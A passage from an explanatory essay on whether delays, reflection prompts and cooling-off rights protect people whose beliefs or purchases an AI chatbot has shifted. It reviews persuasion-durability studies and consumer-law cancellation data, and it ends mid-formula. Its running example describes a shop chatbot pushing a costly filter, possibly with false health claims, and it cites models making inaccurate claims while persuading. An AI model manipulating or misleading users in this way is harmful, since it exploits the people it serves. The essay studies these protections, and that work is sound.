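# Deliberative friction as a safeguard against AI-induced preference and belief change

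## What deliberative friction is and how it might protect a user

Deliberative friction is a step added before, during or after a decision to give the person deciding a chance to reflect. It can be a delay, a question, a warning or a requirement to give a written reason. Consumer law uses it by letting buyers cancel a purchase some days after agreeing to it. Interface designers, who mostly work to remove delay and effort, have begun to add it to chatbots. A newer question is whether it can protect people whose beliefs, preferences or choices an AI system has shifted.

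Suppose a woman asks an online shop's chatbot whether her tap water is safe. Ten minutes later she has a $900 filter and a yearly cartridge subscription in her basket and is about to pay. She would not have bought the filter before the conversation. The chatbot may have told her several false things, or nothing false. A safeguard could make her wait a day, ask her to write down why she needs the filter, or let her buy it and cancel within two weeks. Which of these would help depends on what the conversation changed.

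### Beliefs, preferences and single choices

The conversation may have changed a belief, so that she now thinks her town's water contains lead. It may have changed a preference, so that she cares more about purity and less about money than before. Or it may have changed only a single choice. If the chatbot showed the expensive filter first and she was tired, she could buy it without any change in her beliefs or preferences.

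A safeguard against one of these can fail against another. A right to cancel lets her undo the purchase but does not change her belief about lead, and she may repeat it to her neighbours or buy a similar filter elsewhere. A laboratory report would correct the belief but do little for a buyer who has come to want the purest water available whatever the report says. A night's sleep may remove the tiredness behind a hasty choice, but a false belief would remain and give her the same reason to buy in the morning.

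Success is also measured differently for beliefs, choices and preferences. Anyone can check a belief about lead in the water by testing the water. For choices, an experimenter can compare people who talked to the chatbot with people who did not. Preferences have no such test. One possible standard is the reflective preference, which is the preference a person would endorse after informed and unpressured thought, but it has philosophical difficulties of its own.

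*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which opinionated suggestions from a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) shifted both the views people expressed in writing and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Deleting the model's suggested sentence would have dealt only with the effect on the writing.

### When a friction acts and what it demands

Friction is a broader idea than deliberative friction. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, define design friction as the intentional use of constraints that slow, interrupt or redirect an otherwise effortless workflow. They collected 73 designs from 24 recent papers on human-computer interaction. Most of the designs asked users to contribute more, restricted their access, or changed how the system presented information. Not every obstacle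 encourages thought. Chen and Gero tried randomly alternating capital letters in a chatbot's replies but dropped the idea because it mainly made the replies hard to read.

For a user under influence, the most important properties of a friction are when it acts and whether it requires time, attention, reasoning or action. The table sorts the main forms by both properties, using the water filter as the example.

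| When it acts | Form | Main demand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the influence | Forewarning: telling people before a conversation that the AI may try to persuade them | Attention | A notice above the chat window warns that the assistant may try to sell her something |
| Before the influence | Intent disclosure: telling people what the operator has instructed this particular AI to persuade them of, and how | Attention | The notice adds that the assistant has instructions to recommend the shop's own filters by stressing health risks |
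| Before or during the influence | Cognitive forcing: a design that makes users do some reasoning of their own before they see or accept an AI's advice | Reasoning | She writes down what she needs from a filter before the chatbot recommends one |
| During the influence | Session break: an interruption of a long conversation | Time | The chat closes for ten minutes |
| Before commitment | Reconsideration prompt: a message that asks a person to think again and lets them go on at once | Attention | "Are you sure?", with a button to continue |
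| Before commitment | Waiting period: a required delay before a person can make a decision or before it takes effect | Time | The shop cannot accept her order until tomorrow |
| After commitment | Cooling-off right: a right to cancel a contract without giving a reason, within a fixed time after agreeing to it | Action | She can send the filter back within 14 days |
| After commitment | Opt-in confirmation: a rule under which an agreement lapses unless the person confirms it after a delay | Action | The order lapses unless she confirms it on the third day |

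A cooling-off right and an opt-in confirmation both let a buyer back out after she has agreed, but they differ in what happens if she does nothing. Under a cooling-off right the sale stands, so only buyers who notice a problem and act on it are protected. With opt-in confirmation, the sale lapses unless she confirms it, so the seller needs her to act.

Timing limits what a friction can protect. A forewarning or a cognitive forcing step can affect how a belief forms. Cognitive forcing was developed to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. A cooling-off right begins after the belief and the preference have formed, and it only lets the user cancel the contract.

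Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, gave an early account of how such steps might help people who use or build AI. Their model has two axes. One runs from frictions that inhibit action to frictions that stimulate it. The other runs from frictions that serve a goal the person already has to frictions that open up new possibilities. Crossing the axes gives four types:

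- "Saving me from myself" inhibits an impulse in the service of an existing goal, as a waiting period does.
- "Questioning assumptions" interrupts behaviour on autopilot. Their example is a writing assistant that flags gendered pronouns.
- "Stimulating action" pushes people to do something they would otherwise neglect, as when Tesla's steering software requires drivers to keep hold of the wheel.
- "Deprioritizing efficiency" slows people down so that they explore.

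The model is a way of sorting and inventing designs, and Chen and Schmidt did not test it in an experiment. They do describe how frictions fail, as when some Tesla drivers hung weights on the steering wheel, or wedged oranges into it, to imitate a hand. They also warn that more friction is not inherently better.

Applying the model to persuasion raises a harder problem. "Saving me from myself" assumes that a person's lasting goals are sound and that the problem is a momentary impulse. That may be true of the filter buyer. But if ten minutes of conversation changed her goal, friction that helps her pursue her goals will help her buy the filter.

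### Fast acceptance and slow correction

Most arguments for a pause rely on dual-process theory, the view that judgement combines fast, automatic processes (often called System 1) with slower, effortful reasoning (System 2). *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates the difference with a now-famous problem. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. If the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball, what is the price of the ball?

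Ten cents comes to mind at once, and it is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the difference between them would be only 90 cents. Writing *x* for the price of the ball, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so

2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10, and *x* = 0.05.

The ball costs five cents. Frederick thought that anyone who reflected for even a moment would see the error, and he found signs that some people had. On the answer sheets, people often crossed out "10 cents" and wrote "5 cents", but never the reverse.

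The hope behind deliberative friction is that people accept a persuasive claim quickly but can correct it if they slow down and think, as with the bat-and-ball problem. Three experiments in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) lend this some support. Participants read false information about a criminal defendant or a student, and they were more likely to believe it when they were under time pressure or distracted by a second task. On this account, understanding a statement includes believing it at first, and doubt is a separate, later step that a busy or hurried person may never reach.

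Giving people more time does not necessarily make them take that step. Frederick and Andrew Meyer retested the bat-and-ball problem on thousands of participants, and the blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) reports their results. Without help, 13% answered correctly. Warning people to be careful because many miss the problem raised this to 23%. Telling them that 10 cents was not the answer added between 16 and 23 percentage points, but many still failed. When asked to consider whether the answer might be five cents, 31% got it right. In *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) Business School, Meyer says that time pressure greatly lowers the success rate, but encouraging people to take extra time has little effect.

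Part of the reason may be that people who are wrong do not feel any need to check. In Frederick's earlier data, those who answered "10 cents" guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62%. It also matters whether people produced the answer themselves. Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and had another group work out the prices from the puzzle, most of whom gave those same wrong prices. They then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been told the prices said yes, but three-quarters of those who had produced them tried to argue that they did. If the same holds outside arithmetic, and a chatbot leads the buyer to say "so I need a filter" in her own words, she may defend that conclusion during any pause.

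The theory itself is also disputed. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that its popular versions wrongly assume that only deliberation can produce certain answers, and finds no solid evidence for that assumption. In one meta-analysis he cites, experiments that limited deliberation or favoured intuition raised the share of generous or cooperative choices by only 3.1% on average. So a pause cannot be justified by assuming that people give the chatbot's answer when they respond quickly and their own when they deliberate. The buyer's first reaction to the price, for example, may have been sounder than the one they reached after more thought.

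### Three ways a pause could work

A pause might help by letting a feeling pass. Chen and Schmidt describe waiting periods as a way to temper decisions that people make in a "hot state", when temptation outweighs what they know in calmer moments. If this is the mechanism, a day should protect better than a minute, even if the buyer never thinks about filters in between, and a prompt that she can click away in a second should achieve almost nothing. The benefit should be largest for impulsive choices and small wherever the influence lasts. Researchers can measure how much of the influence lasts as the retained share, which is the part of an immediate persuasive effect still measurable at a later date. If most of a belief change remains after a month, a one-day wait will not have removed it.

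The delay probably also has to take place away from the chatbot. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. They rated the slower replies as more thoughtful. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 5 described using the time themselves, for instance to plan their next question. These were short waits on everyday tasks, and nobody had told the participants to reflect. Still, a pause during a persuasive conversation could raise the user's opinion of the chatbot.

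A delay could instead protect the buyer by giving her time to get new information. During the day's wait, a neighbour might mention that the council publishes lead tests, or she might find the same filter for $300. In that case, the length of the delay matters less than what she learns during it. A wait in which she learns nothing should have no effect, and giving her the same facts immediately should work about as well as a wait. For goods that people learn about by using them, a cooling-off right should work better than a waiting period, because the buyer can try the filter before deciding whether to keep it. But if she spends the wait asking the same chatbot more questions, the delay could strengthen the change it was meant to undo.

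The remaining possibility is that she finds the fault through her own reasoning, without new facts or a change of mood. A few minutes might then be enough if she spends them thinking, and a step that requires reasoning should work better than a blank wait of the same length. Such a step should work when she already knows enough to spot the fault, for example when she can see that the chatbot quoted a lead reading from another town. It should fail when the argument is consistent but rests on an invented figure, because thinking harder does not expose the invention. It should also help some people much more than others, as reflection does on the bat-and-ball problem.

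Many real safeguards allow all three. A 14-day cooling-off right gives the buyer time to calm down, learn more and think, so a rise in cancellations would not show which of these mattered. Separating them requires a comparison that holds one constant, and Su and colleagues designed one that did this for time. They had 398 people write an essay and then look for errors in AI-written passages. In one condition, the chatbot would not generate text for the essay until the writer had stated a position and at least one supporting point. In another, it unlocked on a timetable copied from a writer in the first condition, whatever the new writer had done by then. Of the 60 people whose chatbot unlocked on this timetable before they submitted, 38 had not yet stated a position and a supporting point, including 16 who had written nothing. Writers who had to state a position and a supporting point first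 sent more prompts (7.7 on average against 5.4) and later checked the passages faster, but they were no better at spotting which passages contained errors. The researchers recruited the timetable group separately afterwards, so the comparison is not fully randomised, and the task involved no attempt to persuade anyone.

Requiring users to reflect in writing may not protect them from manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), warnings shown during a conversation with a manipulative chatbot changed users' behaviour compared with no warning, but the same warnings with a compulsory written reflection had no detectable benefit. One explanation the researchers suggest, but did not test, is that writing the reflection used up attention users needed to scrutinise the chatbot's message.

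## How much AI persuasion wears off with time

If the filter buyer does not think about water again during a waiting period, the wait protects her only if the chatbot's influence fades by itself.

Researchers measure how much AI persuasion wears off by asking people for their opinions before a conversation with an AI, straight after it, and again weeks or months later. Each time, they compare the people the AI tried to persuade with a control group. The retained share is the later difference between the groups divided by the immediate one. If the groups differ by 10 points on a 100-point scale straight after the conversation and by 4 points a month later, the retained share is 40%.

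### Political opinions after a month

Most of the evidence concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, which tested 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on a political issue. Participants averaged 7 exchanges over about 9 minutes, though they needed only two to be paid. In one experiment, the researchers surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another, which covered a wider range of issues. The conversations had initially been 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies an immediate effect of about 10 points, of which about 4 remained after a month.

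A passing mood is unlikely to explain a difference that lasts a month. The models persuaded best when they supplied facts and evidence, so part of what lasted may have been belief in their claims, some of which were false. In fact-checking, 19% of the models' claims were rated inaccurate.

The retained shares cover only people who answered both surveys. If people who had drifted back to their old opinion were also less likely to return, the true shares are lower. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how much this could matter. They had 2,306 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, in three rounds lasting about eight minutes. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the conversations moved preferences by a couple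 of percentage points. More than a month later, 84% of participants came back, and the researchers put the retained share at 34%. The share was 25% when they assumed the effect had vanished in everyone who didn't return.

The share also depends on how it is calculated. Lin and colleagues got 34% by measuring how well each person's immediate change predicted their change a month later. A direct comparison between people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who had talked to the pro-Trump one gave 26%, and the remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues had committed to the first method in advance because the direct comparison easily misses small effects. In their simulations, the direct comparison detected a lasting effect in 41% of the scenarios, against 85% for the first method.

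However, those simulations assume that people's first answers contain no error. Someone who gives a candidate 40 points and then 45 eight minutes later may have the same preference both times and be reporting it imprecisely. The second answer would then help to predict the answer a month later even if the chatbot had no effect, so 34% may be too high. The direct comparison avoids this problem, but its results are inconsistent. The effect on people's intention to vote for Harris was 3.06 points immediately and 2.97 points at the follow-up, while the effect on intention to vote for Trump fell from 2.22 points to 0.04. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* treats the third of the effect that remained as evidence that the first shifts were not volatile. These data alone support that conclusion only weakly, though the larger British experiments also support it.

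### Opinions and donations after several months

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared AI models with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional fundraisers. The conversations were about UK policy and typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI models were more persuasive than every human group.

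In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policy gave new ratings. For most, about ten months had passed. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

The 14% is a rough figure. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the retained share could be from about 3% to 26%. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance. Nearly a third of participants did not answer it, though people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

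Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that AI persuasion fades faster than human persuasion. They had thought it might, because the models' long, rapid messages leave little room for counterargument, and attitudes that people have considered carefully tend to last longer. The models kept at least as large a share of their persuasive effect as the humans did. A waiting period designed for pushy salespeople may therefore work about as well against a chatbot, but there is no evidence here that it would work better.

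The same researchers also tested an actual decision. People talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser about the charity Save the Children and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later and chose again, neither effect was detectable.

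For the filter buyer, this is like asking whether she would buy a second filter next spring. She might well say no, but she has already paid for the first. Fading protects her only if it happens before she buys or while she can still cancel.

### Moral judgements and a vaccination decision

Not every effect faded. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about those they had rated below 5. After rating four other acts, they made small talk with a neutral chatbot.

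Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 rated the acts again. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for strictness, with only 26 of these people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Taken at face value, these averages mean that more than 100% of the initial shift remained after two weeks.

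Between the end of the session and the follow-up, the gap narrowed between ratings of the acts participants had discussed with the chatbot and ratings of the acts they had not discussed. In an experiment with a control group, a narrowing gap indicates that the effect is fading. Teng and colleagues interpret the results as lasting persuasion because the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed down, but the design makes that hard to accept. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Ratings of undiscussed acts that started above 5 also fell over the same period.

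At two weeks, the overall difference between the chatbots was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), after the researchers removed two outliers. A smaller effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared in the same comparison.

The task may also explain part of the result. Someone who changes their mind about immigration will meet opposing arguments within days, but hardly anyone will hear about the imaginary manager again, so there is little to reverse their judgement.

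*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial about a decision that participants faced in their own lives. It recruited 1,297 parents whose child had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a cause of several cancers, or who were unsure whether their child had. Some parents talked for at least three minutes to one of two chatbots, which differed mainly in message length. Others read official health materials, and a control group got nothing.

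Immediately afterwards, the chatbot with longer messages had raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations and the one with shorter messages by 0.33. At 15 days, only the chatbot with shorter messages still had a detectable effect, and at 45 days neither did. The official materials' effect was 0.53 standard deviations at first and 0.17 after 45 days, about a third as large. No group reported more vaccinations than the control group.

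The chatbots may still have had some effect at 45 days. Only 893 parents answered then, and more people had left the chatbot groups than the control group even before the first measurement. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically and warn that the trial may have been too small to detect later differences. Still, a page of text had the most lasting effect, so persuasion can last without conversation.

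### What a wait of a few days would remove

Few consumers would accept a month's wait for a water filter, so it matters how much influence disappears in the first days. A survey after 30 days cannot show this, because an effect that fades early and one that fades late can reach the same level by then. In an example close to the result for GPT-4o, 40% of an effect remains at day 30, or *R*(30) = 0.4, where *R*(*t*) is the share that remains after *t* days.

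One possibility is steady exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of its current size every day:

*R*(*t*) = 0.4^(*t*/30)

A one-day wait removes about 3% of the effect (0.4^(1/30) ≈ 0.97 remains), and half is gone after about 23 days.

Alternatively, the effect may have two parts. Suppose that 60% of it is transient, like the excitement of a sales conversation, and halves every two days, while the other 40% is permanent:

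*R*(*t*) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 2^(−*t*/2)

After one day, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.707 = 0.82 remains, so the wait has removed 18%.

| Length of wait | Removed under steady decay | Removed if 60% is transient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 18% |
| 3 days | 9% | 39% |
| 7 days | 19% | 55% |
| 14 days | 35% | 60% |
| 30 days | 60% | 60% |

Nobody has fitted either curve to data, and the two-day half-life is an assumption. The curves illustrate how much the value of waiting depends on how persuasion fades in the first week. If it fades steadily, a one-day wait does almost nothing and each extra day helps about as much as the last. If part of it is transient, a three-day wait achieves well over half of what a month would, and waiting beyond two weeks adds nothing.

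The difference could decide whether the woman buys the filter. Suppose she will buy if her interest is above 50 on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot raised it from 45 to 55. She will change her mind once half of the effect has gone, which takes about 23 days under steady decay but just over 5 days if 60% of the effect is transient. A 14-day wait would therefore prevent the purchase only in the second case. If the chatbot had raised her interest from 45 to 75, it would not fall below 50 within a month in either case.

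The example also assumes that the influence on her fades at the average rate. A retained share of 40% could mean that everyone keeps 40% of their change, or that four people in ten keep all of it and six keep none. In the second case, a wait would remove the influence entirely for most buyers but leave it unchanged for the rest.

Follow-ups in the first week would help distinguish the two curves, because 81% of the effect should remain after seven days if decay is steady, and 45% if most of the effect is transient. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that a short AI conversation made people feel warmer towards supporters of the opposing party. When 924 of the 1,104 participants returned a week later, most of the immediate effect had faded, but a small part remained.

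That looks more like the curve with a transient part. But warmth towards a group may fade faster than a belief about lead in the water, and a steady decline with a shorter half-life could produce the same result. A better test would randomly assign people who had the same conversation to a follow-up after 1, 3, 7 or 30 days. It would survey each person only once, so that no earlier follow-up could remind them of what they had said.

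The ten-month result fits neither curve. 14% of the AI models' persuasive effect remained, whereas steady decay would have left almost nothing and the two-part curve would have left 40%. Combining the two experiments' results is speculative because they used different models and issues. If the results did describe one process, the supposedly permanent part of the two-part curve would be halving roughly every six months. A decline this slow would change that curve's figures for the first two weeks by only about three percentage points.

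### Time without reflection

In all of the persuasion experiments, participants gave their ratings again weeks later, but nobody asked them to reflect in the meantime. The share of the effect that remained, like a count of cancelled contracts, cannot show whether calming down, new information or thought weakened the effect, or whether a prompt to think would have weakened it further.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants straight after the conversation to explain any change in their opinion. There was no comparison group that skipped the question, so its effect is unknown. It could have exposed weak arguments, or it could have made the new opinion last longer by having people put the reasons in their own words.

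After the conversation, Lin and colleagues told participants that the models had instructions to persuade them and that the messages were not impartial advice. If participants heard this before the follow-up survey, it may have sped up the fading. The filter shop's customers would get no such debriefing, so the influence on them could last longer.

An AI's influence can also last when the AI prompts people to reflect. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study with 400 participants, an AI led people through a reflective conversation that increased their intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong. Two weeks later the effect was virtually unchanged. The chatbot in the moral-judgement experiment also worked partly through reflection. It was instructed to ask people for the reasons behind their ratings and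 to offer considerations that pointed the other way. Neither experiment compared a reflective conversation with an unreflective one that argued for the same thing, so reflection may not be why the effects lasted.

To find out what reflection adds to a delay, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same persuasive conversation and three-day wait, but ask only a randomly chosen half to reconsider their opinions during the wait. If both halves ended up with the same opinions, reflection would have added nothing to the delay.

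## Cooling-off rights after a sale

For about sixty years, consumer law has given buyers a limited time to cancel a purchase. The research on how often they cancel concerns human sellers, but the filter buyer would be in much the same position.

### From the doorstep to the withdrawal button

The cooling-off right began in Britain with the Hire Purchase Act 1964. Under hire purchase, a customer takes goods home, pays in instalments and owns them only at the end. A government committee had suggested the right two years earlier. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) quotes the committee's report, which called the idea of letting one side cancel a finished bargain "novel and not inherently attractive". The committee accepted the idea because it thought the customers were "usually ignorant and credulous" and the sellers unscrupulous. It also warned that a salesman who would deceive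 a customer might deceive the finance company about what had happened and when.

Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and other American states followed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a national rule for door-to-door sales in 1972. *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a study by the Australian state agency Consumer Affairs Victoria, describes how the rule worked at the time. Someone who spent $25 or more at home, at work or at a seller's temporary premises could cancel without giving a reason until midnight on the third business day. The salesperson had to tell the buyer about this right and hand over two copies of a cancellation form. The rule does not apply to sales made entirely by mail, phone or online, so it would not help the woman with the water filter.

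Lawmakers had little evidence for choosing three days. At the FTC's hearings in 1971, an official asked Representative Fred Rooney whether he thought the period was long enough, and Rooney replied, "Yes, I do. I really do." Congress had already used three days in a 1968 law on loans secured on a home. The House of Representatives first wanted a three-day waiting period before the borrower signed. Negotiators from the two chambers moved the three days to after the signing and gave no reason.

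People in the European Union who buy online, by phone or on the doorstep have 14 days to withdraw from most contracts. For goods, the period starts on delivery. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 made withdrawal easier from 19 June 2026. A business that sells through a website or app must now offer a withdrawal function there for the whole period, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The customer confirms with a second button, and the business must send an acknowledgement showing the date and time.

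### When the seller has gone

The original theory was that buyers would recover from the sales talk once the seller had left. People at home cannot walk away as they could in a shop, may feel obliged to be polite to a visitor, and sometimes sign just to end the visit. Byron Sher, who analysed the early laws, expected "decompression" soon after the salesman left, so he saw no need for a long cooling-off period. Supporters also wanted buyers to have a chance to compare prices, which was hard to do with the seller present.

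The theory behind cooling-off periods works best if most of the seller's influence disappears within days. That is plausible for the wish to get rid of a salesperson at the door, but the month-long effects of GPT-4o on political opinions suggest it is less plausible for beliefs. A chatbot also remains available after the sale, so a buyer can ask it whether to keep the product.

A case in the Victorian study shows that a buyer can go on believing a sales pitch throughout the cooling-off period. A salesman assessed the children of a woman identified as Louise and told her they were struggling at school and were a couple of years behind in some areas. She and her husband bought an education package for about $8,000 that evening. The children lost interest, and she eventually got $1,000 back. She thought the ten-day right to cancel would probably not have helped, because she still believed during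 those ten days that the programme would work.

### How often buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought had to offer a right to cancel: 1,735 home improvement contractors, 100 gyms and 40 debt management firms. Only 200 (10.7%) answered questions, none of them a debt management firm. Of the 200, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right, and together they had given it at least 162,546 times.

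Among those 155 businesses, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. A further 10% gave no number but used words such as "very few". Only 3% said a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled.

Cancellations were more common where sellers also mentioned the right aloud. Of the 51 sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of the 106 who also told buyers about the right. Sovern suggests that many people do not read the written notice, and that hearing about the right from the seller makes cancelling feel acceptable. One seller who did not mention it said that doing so might "induce a cancellation".

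The difference was statistically significant, but the sellers chose whether to mention the right, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as size. If 1% of buyers cancel, a contractor with 50 customers has a 61% chance of never having seen a cancellation (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61), while one with 500 has a chance of less than 1%. If larger firms were also more likely to mention the right, their size would explain some of the gap.

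A coding decision also widened part of the gap. Eleven sellers gave answers like "very few", which Sovern counted as cancellation rates of 1% to 5%, and all eleven were among those who told buyers. With this coding, 57% of the sellers who told buyers had rates below 1%, compared with 80% of those who did not. If "very few" meant less than 1%, the 57% would rise to about 67%. The difference in the share who said "never" would not change.

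Earlier American studies also found few cancellations. In a 1969 survey of Connecticut dealers, whose customers had one day to cancel, only seven dealers said anyone had used the right. In 1981, the FTC commissioned two studies of its rule. In the first, a survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none of those who had bought from door-to-door sellers or in similar settings had used the rule to cancel. Most said they had known about the right, but about 82% had received their goods only after the three days had passed. Only seven buyers had been unhappy before delivery. The second study was based on interviews with company executives, whose estimates implied that buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

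The Victorian figures look very different. In 2008, interviewers phoned 1,500 people, 600 chosen at random and the rest selected to include enough people who had bought or cancelled something with a cooling-off period. After weighting the answers to represent the state, the researchers estimated that 8% of Victorians had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. Since 43% had made a purchase that carried one, nearly one in five of those buyers had cancelled at least once.

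This does not mean that Victorians cancelled one sale in five, because many people would have made several purchases in two years. Also, 59% of the cancellations were of gas and electricity contracts, which are easy to cancel because the household stays with its old supplier. One customer, Mandy, signed up with a new energy company at her door, then cancelled after she phoned her existing supplier and it offered her a better deal.

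Of the 133 people who had cancelled, 53% said the deal was of no benefit to them or worse than another one, and 35% said the seller had misled them or described the product badly. Only 12% mentioned pressure from the salesperson. The cooling-off period may therefore have helped more by letting people check the offer than by letting them calm down, though people may also prefer to say that they found a better deal than that they gave in to a salesperson.

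Many other buyers had doubts but did not cancel. About a quarter of buyers had second thoughts, rising to 37% for door-to-door sales and 49% for telephone sales. When asked why they had not cancelled, 23% of these buyers said the cooling-off period had already ended, 16% had not thought about it and 9% found it too hard. Only 3% said they did not know about the right to cancel, although a third of all buyers had been unaware of it when they bought.

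### Why people keep what they have bought

Psychologists have described several tendencies that work against cancelling. One is the endowment effect, which is valuing something more because one owns it. The economist Jack Knetsch randomly gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap one for the other. Of those given a mug, 89% kept it, while only 10% of those given chocolate swapped it for a mug. If owning the mug made no difference, about the same share of both groups should have ended up with one.

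The filter buyer may feel this before the parcel arrives. In another experiment that Sovern cites, merely holding a coupon for a restaurant made people prefer that restaurant. People also tend to underestimate how attached they will become to a thing. A buyer who thinks "I can always send it back" is predicting what she will want next week, but owning the product may change what she wants.

Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. It favours keeping the money until the buyer signs, when the purchase becomes the status quo and it favours keeping the filter. She also wants to see herself as consistent, and admitting a mistake is unpleasant, so she may look for reasons why she was right. Studies at racetracks found that people became more confident in a horse once they had picked it.

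These tendencies probably need different remedies. Inertia should weaken if somebody asks the buyer to choose again, and weaken more if doing nothing cancels the sale. A buyer who is defending her decision may respond to the same question by defending it again. Extra days would help with neither problem, but they would give her more time to find out whether the filter does what the chatbot said it would.

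A right to cancel can make people more willing to buy. Sovern asked sellers about this, and 31% of those who answered thought it did. Paul Harrison, a marketing researcher at Deakin University in Australia, told The New Daily (*Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us*, 2016) that mentioning the right is a deliberate tactic and part of sales training. A buyer who is less careful because she can cancel, and then doesn't cancel, is worse off than if she had known the sale was final.

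### Agreements that lapse unless the buyer confirms them

Under opt-in confirmation, the buyer's inertia works against the seller, because a buyer who does nothing is not bound by the sale. The idea is almost as old as the right to cancel. In 1970, the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, proposed a model law under which a doorstep sale would bind buyers only if they later confirmed it in writing.

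Harrison and a colleague, Josh Newton, compared the two approaches in an online survey of 759 consumers. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) gives the main results. The centre, which campaigns for opt-in confirmation, had commissioned the study. Everyone made an initial choice and then had a chance to change to an alternative:

- In the cooling-off group, people had to make contact if they wanted to change their minds. Nobody did.
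- In the opt-in group, people had to make contact to confirm their decision. Nobody did that either.
- In a further group, somebody contacted the participants and asked whether they wanted to opt in. This time 30% changed to the alternative, and 70% kept their first choice.

The centre concludes that the 30% who switched preferred the alternative, and that inertia had kept others from choosing it. That is plausible, but being asked may have suggested to some participants that they ought to switch. A fairer test would be to also ask people who had started with the alternative, and see whether a similar share switched the other way.

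The absence of cancellations is also hard to reconcile with the Victorian survey, in which nearly one in five buyers had cancelled something. The participants who never cancelled were answering an online survey and had no unwanted contract to escape, so they may have had less reason to act than someone facing a real bill.

In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, Harrison recommends that a sale made at home should lapse unless the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime. His experiment only partly supports this proposal. Participants changed their minds only when somebody contacted them, and the proposal would forbid the seller from doing so. If real buyers were as passive as the participants, every sale would lapse, including those that buyers wanted. Harrison replies that people will confirm if they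 want the product badly enough, but nobody in the experiment confirmed anything without a prompt.

A neutral body, rather than the seller, could send the question. The filter buyer's bank, for example, might message her on the second day: "Do you still want this filter? If you do not reply, we will cancel the order." This would prompt her to reconsider without another sales pitch, but if she still believed that her water contained lead, she would probably say yes.

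### What a low cancellation rate can mean

Sovern concludes that cooling-off rights probably give consumers only an illusion of protection. One objection is that buyers who do not cancel may be content. In the FTC's consumer study, 78% were "very satisfied" with what they bought. Many companies also let customers cancel before the law required it, so there may have been few problems left for the rule to fix.

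Another objection is that the right may prevent hard selling. Sellers have less reason to push bad deals if they expect customers to cancel them. Cancellations would then be rare because the rule had worked.

How strong this deterrent is depends on what a cancellation costs the seller. Suppose that pressure wins some extra sales, that the seller earns *m* on each sale that stands and loses *c* on each one cancelled, and that a share *q* of these extra customers cancel. The average profit on an extra sale is

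(1 − *q*)*m* − *qc*,

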